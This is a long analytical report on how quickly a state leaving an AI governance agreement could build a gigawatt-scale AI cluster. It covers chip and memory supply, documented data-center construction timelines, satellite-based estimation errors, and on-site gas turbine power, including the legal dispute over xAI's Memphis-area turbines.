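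Washington can also withdraw its approval, and it probably would if China had just left an AI agreement. That would limit future deliveries but would not affect chips already in the country, and the rule for usable compute counts every ungoverned chip in hand, whatever year it arrived. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM on a large scale in 2024 when they saw restrictions coming. A government that planned its exit two years ahead might do the same with whole chips, unless the agreement had already put locks on every chip it could buy.

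Smuggling is another source of chips. Wccftech's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers* relays a Bloomberg report on plans for Chinese sites with more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The American sources Bloomberg asked knew nothing about such chips, perhaps because the smuggling was well hidden or because the chips did not exist. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be useful, but it would need only about a tenth of the power of a one-gigawatt site.

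Smuggled memory could make a larger difference, because it would let Huawei finish more of its own chips. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. The memory would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausibly large. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, still only 11 percent of Nvidia's production.

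A state attempting a breakout, though, would not need anything close to 11 million H100e, which is ten times what Colossus 2 has today. On the same assumptions, a tenth of that smuggled memory would cost a little over $4 billion and add about a million H100e. A large government could afford that. Moving the memory would be harder, since Epoch AI roughly estimates that smuggled HBM will support only about 80,000 new chips in 2026.

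A government could also avoid both the chip shortage and the construction by renting computers in other countries. But the owner or the host country's government could cut off access. If the host country belonged to the arrangement, using the rented chips would require its partners' consent, so they would not be ungoverned compute. Renting would work best in a country outside the arrangement that had plenty of chips and was willing to displease the members. Even there, the renter would still depend on another party's permission, which it was trying to avoid.

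Outsiders may also be underestimating Chinese production, but counting companies other than Huawei does not raise the total much, partly because they compete with Huawei for the same Chinese memory. Cambricon, a rival designer, aims to make half a million accelerators in 2026, according to Xataka. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI compute made in China, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100e.

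The Huawei estimate has some outside support, since *The Wall Street Journal* also reported that the company expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. An earlier Bloomberg report, relayed by IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, described a plan for about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole range. Each 910C contains two main dies (single pieces of silicon), so 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 910Cs. The newer estimate is almost twice as high, so expectations for Huawei can rise a long way within a year.

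Epoch AI bases its estimate of Huawei's production on the supply of memory, so the estimate does not depend on finding the data centers where the chips end up. Hidden data centers are therefore less of a problem for these numbers, even though Epoch estimates that its database of sites covers only about 45 percent of the world's AI compute.

The chip shortage may also ease by the time there is any multi-party control to escape. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese memory makers increase the wafers they devote to HBM eighteenfold from the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e in a year. Epoch AI calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends on a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. But 12 million H100e would need about 10 GW of IT power even at Colossus 2's power per H100e, so China would have to build ten sites of about 1 GW each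 to use a single year's chips.

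## How long gigawatt sites have taken to build

Only two known AI data centers had more than a gigawatt of IT power in late November 2026. Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 MW and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW, though Amazon's statements cast doubt on the second figure. The evidence on how long a gigawatt site takes to build therefore comes from a handful of projects, some unfinished, and most of the dates come from one organization.

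### How Epoch AI dates a site

Epoch AI measures build time from the first land clearing or construction that it can see in satellite images or find in local permits. It counts a site as operational when it has evidence of a live electrical load, or when it sees a finished building with cooling and power equipment in place. Without better evidence, it estimates the operational date by adding 150 days for fit-out to the day the roof was complete. It uses a later date if the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then.

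It also estimates when each site reaches 1 GW of facility power. This is easier to reach than 1 GW of IT power, because at Epoch AI's usual ratios a site needs only 714 to 833 MW for its servers to have 1 GW of facility power.

Low-resolution satellite images arrive about every three days when the sky is clear, but Epoch AI has only five to seven high-resolution images of most of the sites discussed here, so a date often means that something had happened by that day. At Colossus 2, the gas turbines were not fully connected in an image from September 8, 2025, but looked connected by October 19. Epoch AI dates the start of the first computing cluster to October 19, though it could have started up to six weeks earlier.

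The power figures come from cooling equipment, chip counts or company documents. The dates and power figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* rest partly on a share-sale filing by SpaceX, which now controls the site. The filing gives about 210 MW for the servers in the first cluster. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to allow for other IT equipment:

210 MW × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW of IT power

Estimates based only on cooling equipment are less reliable. When Epoch AI tested its cooling model against other evidence, the results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. But it once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no visible cooling fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale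 AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes its dates harder for outsiders to check.

The revisions show the size of the errors better than the stated ranges do. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four buildings at Abilene were running. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips there, said that 200 MW was operational, enough for about two buildings. An earlier version of Epoch AI's list of record holders gave Meta's Prometheus site 760,000 H100e in late May 2026, but the current estimate for that month is 419,000. Both errors made construction look faster than it was. Epoch AI's recent dates are probably somewhat early, especially those inferred from a building's roof using a rule of thumb, so relying on them could make a state's breakout look faster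 than it would be.

An error in a site's estimated power also causes an error in its estimated construction time. If Epoch AI's June 2026 figure for Colossus 2 were too high by its usual margin, a factor of 1.4, the site would have had 676 MW instead of 946 MW. At the rate the site was growing, that would have put it about three months behind the estimate. The same proportional error would cause a larger timing error at a site that was growing more slowly.

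### The record so far

The table gives the number of days from the first visible work to each level of IT power. The last figures for Abilene, New Carlisle and Prometheus are estimates.

| Site | Work begins | IT power (days since work began) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | April 24, 2024 | 35 MW (109), 139 MW (131), 278 MW (299), 340 MW (454) |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 28, 2025 | 239 MW (233), 490 MW (402), 946 MW (472) |
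| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 31, 2024 | 103 MW (483), 206 MW (572), 412 MW (722), 618 MW (832), 824 MW (884) |
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | February 9, 2024 | 398 MW (500), 626 MW (683), 910 MW (773), 1,037 MW (983) |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | April 14, 2022 | 76 MW (1,279), 368 MW (1,375), 471 MW (1,600), 676 MW (1,691) |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2023 | 369 MW (roughly three years) |
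| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | October 8, 2023 | 42 MW (612), 87 MW (947), 170 MW (1,045) |

The two Memphis sites are by far the fastest, and both began with a large building already standing.

### What xAI did in 122 days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put Colossus 1 into a vacant Electrolux factory. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, the company said that it built the first major system in about 122 days and doubled it in 92 more, to around 200,000 chips.

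The dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* roughly support the first claim. Work began with a new road on April 24, 2024, and 131 days later, on September 2, the site had 100,000 H100e on 139 MW of IT power, up from 35 MW three weeks earlier. The doubling seems to have taken longer than xAI said. xAI's figures put it on day 214, but Epoch AI dates it to February 17, 2025, which was day 299.

*xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the first Memphis cluster as "erected from scratch in 122 days." "From scratch" is generous, because xAI used an existing factory building and got some of its early power through an existing substation. The 122 days also exclude the search for the factory and any earlier talks with chip suppliers and utilities.

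The site still had no permanent power supply at the end of that time. The local utilities had approved 150 MW of grid service, in stages, with another 150 MW to follow after more substation work. At Epoch AI's usual ratio for companies like xAI, 139 MW of IT power needs about 195 MW of facility power, so the approved grid supply would not have covered the cluster at full load. Mobile gas generators helped to fill the gap. Cleanview, which tracks data center power projects, says the first generators arrived about four months before xAI switched the site on, and that the grid was supplying 150 MW by May 2025.

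Colossus 1's four-month record is real, but it was for a seventh of a gigawatt in an existing building. The site has never had more than 340 MW, and it dropped to 268 MW for a few weeks in 2025 while workers replaced its cooling equipment.

### Colossus 2 and the twelve-month gigawatt

Colossus 2 is a better guide to how long a rushed gigawatt site takes to build. xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse on March 7, 2025, a week after Epoch AI saw land being cleared beside it. By August 22, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted enough cooling at the site for roughly 200 MW. They concluded that xAI had done in six months what took 15 months at Abilene.

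According to Epoch AI's dates, the first cluster came online on day 233, about eight weeks after the cooling. Epoch AI had projected in November 2025 that the site would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, 12 months after land clearing. The site had only 490 MW of IT power on April 6, or about 690 MW of facility power, and 946 MW of IT power on June 15, or well over 1 GW of facility power. It therefore passed 1 GW between 13 and 15.5 months after work began, at least about two months late.

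Musk announced a gigawatt at Colossus 2 much earlier. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI's researchers found only about 350 MW of cooling at the time, too little to run a gigawatt of chips, however many were installed. A treaty partner that relied on company announcements could be wrong by a factor of three, although in this case the mistake would have made it act too soon rather than too late.

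Colossus 2 took between 15.5 and 21 months to reach a full gigawatt of IT power, the stricter measure. Epoch AI's pages still listed 946 MW in early November 2026, but 1,246 MW by the end of the month.

This is the fastest gigawatt-scale build on record, and xAI had some unusual advantages. Besides the warehouse, it had the site of a former power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. It could also rent many of the turbines and buy chips directly from Nvidia. A government could probably find a similar warehouse and grant the same permission, but its access to turbines and chips would depend on who was still willing to supply them.

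### Sites that started with bare ground

For a state with no suitable building, Abilene and New Carlisle are better comparisons. At Abilene, the first chips began to arrive in June 2025, 13 months after land clearing. The first building was fully running by late September, almost 16 months after clearing, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. One building there has 103 MW of IT power, or about 147 MW of facility power. Epoch AI chose the 147 MW figure after comparing six sources, which range from 139 to 190 MW per building, so the size is fairly well established by the standards of this subject.

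The other seven buildings at Abilene followed much faster because crews worked on several at once. The site went from one building to an estimated eight in 13 months, and should have passed 1 GW of facility power around November 1, 2026. That was 29 months after land clearing, about twice as long as Colossus 2 took. Epoch AI dated the last two buildings by comparing them with how an earlier building looked seven months before it opened. Oracle confirmed six buildings on its September earnings call but gave no date for the rest.

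Sources differ widely on how long New Carlisle took to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists seven buildings as running on day 500 and 16 on day 773. At Epoch AI's usual ratio for Amazon, 16 buildings need about 1.09 GW of facility power, so the site would have passed a gigawatt in March 2026, after 25 months.

Amazon reported fewer buildings in operation than Epoch AI, which counted all 18 on the two campuses as running in October. According to Baxtel's *Amazon*, an entry in a directory of data centers, Amazon said in November 2026 that seven of the nine buildings on the north campus were operational and that the last two would follow in the first half of 2027. Baxtel also relays that all nine buildings on the south campus were complete, but that eight would come online "within weeks" and the ninth in early 2027.

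Amazon's account of New Carlisle is more likely to be right than Epoch AI's, because Amazon knows which of its buildings are running, while Epoch AI inferred most of its dates from roofs and generators. Amazon might mean something narrower by "online" than Epoch AI does, perhaps handing the whole building over to its customer. If Amazon is right, the site had seven working buildings and about 400 MW of IT power for nearly a year and a half, while Epoch AI's estimate rose past 1 GW. The site would then reach 1 GW of facility power around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, nearly three years after land clearing. Amazon's account suggests that the 150-day rule can be far too short.

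Sources also disagree about when construction at New Carlisle began. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) puts the start in September 2024 and says that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI saw land clearing in February 2024 and dates the same seven buildings to June 2025, more than 16 months later. The article also calls the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when 23 of the 30 planned buildings were still missing.

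### Which sites met their dates

In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. It estimated that the sites it tracked would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. The table compares those projections with later evidence, using Epoch AI's usual ratios to convert IT power to facility power.

| Site | Projected date for 1 GW of facility power | What happened |
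|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate; about the turn of 2027 by Amazon's account |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between early April and mid-June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | Still short in late November 2026 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Still short in late November 2026; about mid-2027 on the current schedule |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About November 1, 2026 |

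None of the five sites reached one gigawatt by the date Epoch AI projected, even though it made the projections two to eight months ahead, when most of the buildings were already visible from above. The sites that did reach a gigawatt were mostly two to four months late.

Microsoft's site near Atlanta may have fallen short of a gigawatt simply because it is smaller than expected. Epoch AI had called it a borderline case from the start. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI 'superfactory' opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reports that the site began operating in October 2025, on a campus that another company, QTS, was developing. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts its IT power at 636 MW in July 2026, or 760 to 890 MW of facility power, and projects no further growth.

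Prometheus is the clearest example of a site with buildings but no power. Meta put up weatherproof tents to save time, and Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* says 12 of them at the northern end looked complete in August 2026, but their power plants were not ready. Epoch AI expected six to start operating by the end of November, about 18 months after land clearing in that part of the site. The other six may not start until July 2028, when a third plant is due, though Epoch AI calls that date conservative. Cleanview lists a third-quarter 2026 target for the first two plants, so they were late too.

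On that schedule, Prometheus will take more than five years to reach a gigawatt of facility power, well outside the projected range. That figure is a misleading guide to how fast a determined builder could go, because it is measured from two ordinary buildings in 2022, three years before the tents.

Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would open in March 2026, and its later data show the first phase running in mid-April. Baxtel reports that Microsoft has been developing the campus since 2023, on land once meant for the manufacturer Foxconn, and that the company has since declared the first phase fully operational.

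The rest of Fairwater has been delayed and scaled down. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW of facility power, in the second quarter of 2028. One reason is that Microsoft paused work on the second phase. According to Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data Center*, Microsoft bought the land in December 2023, began preparing it in September 2024, paused in January 2025 to review the design, and resumed in November. A government in a hurry could avoid the ten-month pause. The nine months between the purchase and the first site work would be harder to see from outside, and none of Epoch AI's build times include a comparable period.

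The next Stargate sites do not look any faster. Five of them, each planned for 1.2 to 2.2 GW of facility power, began construction between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI projects that all five will be complete in the fourth quarter of 2028, about three years later. The shared completion date, despite the sites' different sizes, suggests a deadline for the whole program more than five separate estimates. Parts of each site should open well before that date.

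### Huawei's slow site

Huawei's data center at Horinger has grown far more slowly than any of the American sites. Work began on October 8, 2023, with land clearing in three zones. The site had 42 MW of IT power after 612 days and 170 MW after 1,045 days, according to Epoch AI's page on the site, as updated on November 6, 2026. Another building should bring it to 216 MW in December 2026, and Epoch AI expects the next one in February 2028.

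The first building was not especially late. Its 612 days compare with 483 at Abilene and 500 at New Carlisle. What sets Horinger apart is how little came after it:

| Site | IT power added per month after the first stage |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 90 MW |
| Abilene | 55 MW |
| Horinger | 9 MW |

Abilene's builders worked on eight large buildings at roughly the same time. Huawei had a few smaller ones in progress at any time, and in August 2026 it had only one new building under construction. It had not started another in the western zone, where it had cleared the land almost three years earlier. This looks more like a choice about how much to build than an inability to build.

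A shortage of chips could explain the choice. Huawei's production depends on scarce memory, and the company would have little reason to rush a building it could not fill. Building 4's history fits this explanation. It was structurally complete in February 2025 except for some cooling towers, but it did not run until May 2026. Building 1, which was complete in the same satellite image, was running within four months, so Huawei evidently could finish a building quickly when it wanted to.

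But the images would look the same if the cooling towers had arrived late, or if the site lacked customers or money. Huawei's output also counts against the chip explanation. Between June 2025 and August 2026 Horinger gained about 62,000 H100e, only 7 percent of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could have filled the site several times over if it had kept more of its chips. If chips did hold Horinger back, it was because Huawei sent them elsewhere, and a government that wanted this site full could order Huawei to send them there.

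Better evidence could distinguish between the explanations. If finished buildings have cooling and power but their roofs give off little heat, that would suggest a lack of chips or customers. Drone operators have already used infrared video to work out which of Meta's tents were running, though doing the same at a Huawei site would be harder. Records of when Huawei ordered and received its cooling towers would show whether they were late. It would also help to know whether workers were idle while buildings were half finished. The most useful test may be whether Huawei starts five buildings at once after Chinese memory output grows as expected. If it does, a shortage of chips was probably why it had not done so before.

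Other Chinese sites may have been built faster, but most of their start dates are missing. Epoch AI estimates that a similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu took 550 days to become fully operational, compared with about two years for a typical building at Horinger, but that is still no faster than the first building at Abilene. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei roughly doubled, to about 130,000 H100e, around the start of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a new 118 MW site at Ulanqab that opened on November 1, but build times are missing for both. Z.AI's reported gigawatt data center might be a much bigger exception, but it is unclear when work on it began and how much of it is running.

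Estimates for China also change a lot. On November 6, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Wuhu's compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, while its estimate of the site's power changed by only 2 MW. Buildings are easier to measure than the chips inside them, so a treaty partner using satellite images would learn how much compute a Chinese site could hold well before it learned how much was installed.

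### The largest site keeps getting larger

The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Several companies' sites have held the record, which rose from 100,000 H100e at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to about 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in late November 2026.

Power has grown more slowly, because each new generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt. Colossus 1 began with 1.4 kW of IT power per H100e, and Colossus 2 has about 0.85 kW. Power doubled every eight or nine months between Colossus 1 (139 MW) and Colossus 2 (1,246 MW). Measured instead from New Carlisle, which had 398 MW in June 2025, the doubling time is between ten and eleven months.

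The largest site can double in size every seven months without construction getting faster, even though each site takes two or three years to build, as long as companies keep starting bigger projects in parallel. This makes it hard for a state that starts late to catch up. If it took 29 months to build something like Abilene and the trend held, the largest site elsewhere would grow about 18-fold in that time. If it took 15.5 months, as Colossus 2 did, the largest site would grow four- to fivefold. If an agreement stopped its members from expanding, their largest site would stay the same size, and even a slow builder could catch up.

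The computing capacity of the largest site may not keep doubling every seven months. If it did, it would exceed 8 million H100e by the second quarter of 2028. The largest site Epoch AI knows to be planned for that quarter is Fairwater Wisconsin, with about 4.5 million, and its schedule has already slipped once.

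## Generating power on site instead of waiting for the grid

A company with its own power plant can open a data center before the utility has finished studying the grid connection. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' sample, American sites that generated most of their power on site opened about a year sooner than sites that relied on the grid. But the company has to buy or rent the generators, and the wait for the largest ones is now longer than many grid queues.

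### What can run a site without the grid

Large sites such as Abilene and Colossus 2 have used natural gas turbines. A turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. Small turbines produce up to about 35 MW, and some fit on trailers. A rental company with units in stock can deliver them within months. The newest large models produce 290 to 450 MW each, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026). A new customer may wait years for one. A builder can start with turbines alone and later add equipment that makes steam from their exhaust to generate more electricity from the same gas.

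Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders. They usually produce between 2 and 20 MW each, start within minutes and use somewhat less fuel than small turbines. Ships, mines and factories use similar engines, so a buyer has more makers to choose from. A gigawatt's worth would still be a very large order, and one to two years is a reasonable guess for delivery.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They waste less of the gas than turbines do and cause little local pollution. Each module produces only a few hundred kilowatts, so a gigawatt takes more than 3,000 of them. A maker with modules in stock can supply tens of megawatts in a few months, but that is weak evidence of how fast it could supply a gigawatt.

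Solar panels need no fuel and are mass-produced, but even in a sunny desert they deliver only about a quarter of their nameplate capacity on average. One gigawatt of firm power therefore takes at least 4 GW of panels, plus 14 to 16 GWh of batteries for the night and some extra for cloudy weeks. At about five acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 20,000 acres, more than 20 times the area of the Abilene site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend small solar grids to supply power until a grid connection arrives, which is more realistic. A state in a hurry would probably also keep gas generators and use the panels to save fuel.

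### How many generators a gigawatt takes

Generators break down and need maintenance, so a site without a grid connection has to own more of them than it runs. Suppose each generator works 95 percent of the time and breakdowns are independent of each other. If the site needs m generators and owns n, the chance that it has full power at a given moment is:

sum, for k from 0 to n − m, of C(n, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ

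Here k is the number of generators out of service, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k generators from n. The table shows how many generators a site needs to supply 1 GW of facility power if its owner accepts a shortfall for at most about 14 hours a year.

| Generator | Needed for 1 GW | Owned, with reserve | Total nameplate capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW engine | 100 | 113 | 1.13 GW |
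| 35 MW turbine | 29 | 35 | 1.23 GW |
| 400 MW turbine | 3 | 5 | 2 GW |

With exactly 29 small turbines and no reserve, all of them would be working at once only 23 percent of the time. Large turbines need the biggest reserve because each breakdown removes 400 MW. Under the same assumptions, fuel cells need a reserve of only 6 or 7 percent. Solar panels need almost none for breakdowns, but their output depends on the weather.

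The estimate of 35 turbines depends heavily on the assumption that each one works 95 percent of the time. If worn rental units worked 90 percent of the time, the site would be short of full power for the equivalent of 20 days a year and would need four more turbines to meet the original standard. Breakdowns are also not fully independent, because a pipeline failure stops every turbine at once and a heat wave reduces the output of all of them.

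But a state racing to finish a training run might accept running without reserve turbines. Losing one of 29 turbines cuts power by about 3 percent, and the operator can switch off a few racks until it is repaired. The state could open its site with 29 turbines and add the reserve later.

### How much gas they burn

EPA knew of no new medium-sized turbine, the class that includes 35 MW units, that turned more than 38 percent of its fuel's heat into electricity. At 38 percent, the heat a gigawatt needs is:

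1,000 MW ÷ 0.38 ≈ 2,630 MW

Over 24 hours that comes to about 63,000 megawatt-hours of heat, or 215 billion British thermal units (Btu), the standard US unit for the energy in gas. A cubic foot of gas holds a little over 1,000 Btu, so the site burns about 210 million cubic feet (6 million cubic meters) a day at full load. Engines would need perhaps 190 million cubic feet, and fuel cells around 160 million.

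The site would use only about 0.2 percent of the gas consumed in America, but all of it has to arrive at one place. A large interstate pipeline carries one or two billion cubic feet a day, so the site would need a tenth to a fifth of a pipeline's capacity. If the pipeline has no spare capacity, or is 50 miles away, someone has to build a new line across other people's land, which is the same problem that slows grid connections.

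Trucking in diesel is a poor substitute for a gas pipeline. A gigawatt of turbines running on diesel would need about 1.6 million gallons a day, or roughly 200 tanker loads. That might be tolerable for a few days during a pipeline failure, if the turbines can burn diesel as well as gas. According to industry comments in EPA's rule, most are not built to use both fuels.

### Why the site also needs batteries

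During a training run, thousands of chips do arithmetic at the same time, then wait while they exchange results, so the site's power draw can drop and jump back within a second. If the training program crashes, hundreds of megawatts of demand can disappear at once.

On an isolated site, a few dozen turbines have to absorb sudden changes in the cluster's power demand that a public grid would spread across many large generators. The turbines speed up when the load falls and slow down when it returns, because their fuel controls take time to respond. If the speed drifts too far, protective equipment disconnects the generators, and the whole site can lose power.

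Batteries prevent this by charging when demand drops and discharging when it returns. This requires high power but little stored energy. If demand falls by 300 MW for two seconds, the batteries must absorb 300 MW but store only about 170 kilowatt-hours, roughly what two or three electric cars hold. Covering for a failed 35 MW turbine for ten minutes while another starts takes much more energy, about 5,800 kilowatt-hours.

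At Colossus 2, Epoch AI saw a battery facility connected to the building in September 2025, before the turbines in Mississippi were fully connected. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues identify the batteries as Tesla Megapacks, which are the size of shipping containers. An operator without enough batteries can keep the load level by having the chips do useless arithmetic during the pauses, but this wastes gas.

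### What xAI did in Memphis and Southaven

xAI has tried on-site generation on the largest scale so far, and its experience shows how little the law slowed it down. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, it ran up to 35 turbines that the NAACP, an American civil rights organization, said had no permits. It later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*.

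Local opposition made it difficult to do this again in Memphis. For Colossus 2, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile away across the state line. An old power plant is a good site because it probably already has a gas supply nearby. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe medium-voltage lines from the plant to the data center. These lines may also have reduced the need for the large transformers that take more than two years to arrive.

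In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines would not need permits. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP says that xAI installed turbines from August to December 2025, and that by April 2026 the plant had at least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW.

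The exemption saved xAI a lot of time. Mississippi's permit board did not approve a permanent 41-turbine plant until March 2026, according to Mississippi Free Press. By then the first computing cluster had been running for about five months. The NAACP and two other groups appealed the permit in April.

By late July 2026 there were 69 temporary turbines at Southaven. If the later ones were the same average size as the first 27, about 18 MW, all 69 could produce 1,265 MW. At Epoch AI's usual ratio for xAI, that would support about 900 MW of IT power, which matches its estimate from the turbines visible in June. xAI had therefore built more than a gigawatt of on-site generation in about a year, but it would have no reserve if every server ran at full power.

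### The dispute over "portable" turbines

In January 2026, the EPA published a rule on turbines that weakened xAI's legal position. The rule mainly sets emission limits, but it also treats most turbines on trailers as stationary sources of pollution. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, goes further in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, describing the rule as a ruling that such turbines need permits before they run.

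EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) creates a category for temporary turbines with lighter paperwork and a limit on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. A turbine that stays for more than 24 months loses temporary status for its whole period of operation, and the owner cannot restart the 24-month period by replacing it with another temporary turbine. The category allows turbines to burn up to 850 million Btu of fuel an hour, enough for about 95 MW at 38 percent efficiency, so nearly any turbine that fits on a trailer would qualify.

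The rule also exempts portable turbines that EPA regulates as nonroad engines, a category for movable machinery. EPA has no such regulations for turbines yet. The law firm Clark Hill's *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) explains that the exemption will take effect only if EPA adopts emission standards and a certification process in a separate rule. EPA may still adopt such a rule. Its air chief, Aaron Szabo, said in March 2026 that the agency was considering treating large generators at data centers as mobile, according to Collins and Boudreau's *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (2026).

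The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026, and in May it asked for an emergency order to stop the turbines. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the federal government alone could end such a lawsuit. It described the turbines as a matter of national security because federal agencies, including the Pentagon, use AI tools.

Judge Debra Brown rejected that request on October 19. On October 30 she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit and found that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. At that point she had not ruled on the emergency order, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. On November 30 the government asked for permission to appeal, according to *Feds Seek Appeal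 On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026).

*SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (Campbell, 2026) describes xAI's agreement with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 and replace them with the permitted 1.2 GW plant. The company said at the end of August that it had shut down the first 11. Any of the original 27 that remain in 2027 will have stayed longer than the 12 months the regulator first assumed. The new plant probably cannot power the whole site at full load on its own. Epoch AI estimated 946 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 in June 2026, which needs about 1.3 GW of facility power at its usual ratio.

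Fines probably wouldn't have changed xAI's decision. The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or at most about $100 million a month if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and the 27 turbines could power more than three of those. An order to switch off the turbines would cost xAI far more than the fine, but the plant had been running for about a year when Brown issued her October rulings. A government building its own cluster could presumably expect even less resistance from its regulators.

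### The wait for turbines

GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large turbines, had 62 GW of orders and reserved production slots in the third quarter of 2025. By the following summer it had 116 GW, and Jaffe (2026) reports that its deliveries now extend to 2031. Siemens Energy had orders for 69 GW, and Mitsubishi had orders for 35 GW of large turbines.

In December 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, expected the company's gas turbines to be sold out through 2030 by the end of 2026, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. Earlier descriptions of the company as sold out through 2028 are therefore out of date. A new customer will probably wait longer than two to three years for a large turbine. The Vanguard USA cites a report by Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, that puts some waits above five years.

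Even the 2031 date depends on new factory capacity. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in the quarter Jaffe describes. At that rate, the 116 GW backlog would take almost ten years to deliver. At the 24 GW a year the company plans to reach by 2028, it would take a little under five. Some of the backlog is reservations rather than firm orders, so a few customers may drop out and free their places in the queue.

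Price is less of an obstacle. Utility Dive reports an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for American turbine orders, which Strazik called a fair illustration of the market. At that price, the 35 turbines in the worked example would cost about $3 billion, or 8 percent of Epoch AI's $38 billion figure for a gigawatt of IT power. A government could offer double, adding only about $3 billion to the cost of the project, and another customer might well sell its place in the queue for that.

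Small turbines, engines and fuel cells have separate order books. Rental companies keep some units ready, but their fleets are small. Solaris, xAI's main turbine supplier, owned about 600 MW in September 2025, and about 400 MW of that already served xAI. xAI also accounted for 67 percent of Solaris's order book, so another buyer would have found very little left to rent.

A state under embargo would have to buy its turbines outside the West. Chinese companies make large turbines, partly with foreign designs or partners, and Dongfang Electric has developed its own 50 MW model. Russia also builds turbines of around 110 to 170 MW, but in small numbers. Estimates of how many turbines either country could spare for an unexpected customer are far less certain than the Western figures. Engines would be easier to find because more countries make them.

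A government that plans ahead could avoid the factory queue by buying turbines before it needs them. Turbines are ordinary power equipment, and many countries could plausibly buy a few dozen trailer-mounted ones as an emergency reserve for hospitals and cities. The purchase would give a treaty partner little reason for alarm, unlike an order for 500,000 AI chips. If the government later left the agreement, it could drive the turbines to a site with a gas pipeline.

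### Where on-site power stops helping

For the first gigawatt, on-site generation removes most of the wait for the grid. That gigawatt needs about 1.2 GW of small turbines, a tenth of what GE Vernova ships in a year at its recent pace, and xAI got roughly that much to Southaven in a year. On-site plants can also be late, as at Prometheus, where Meta's tents were finished before their gas plants were ready.

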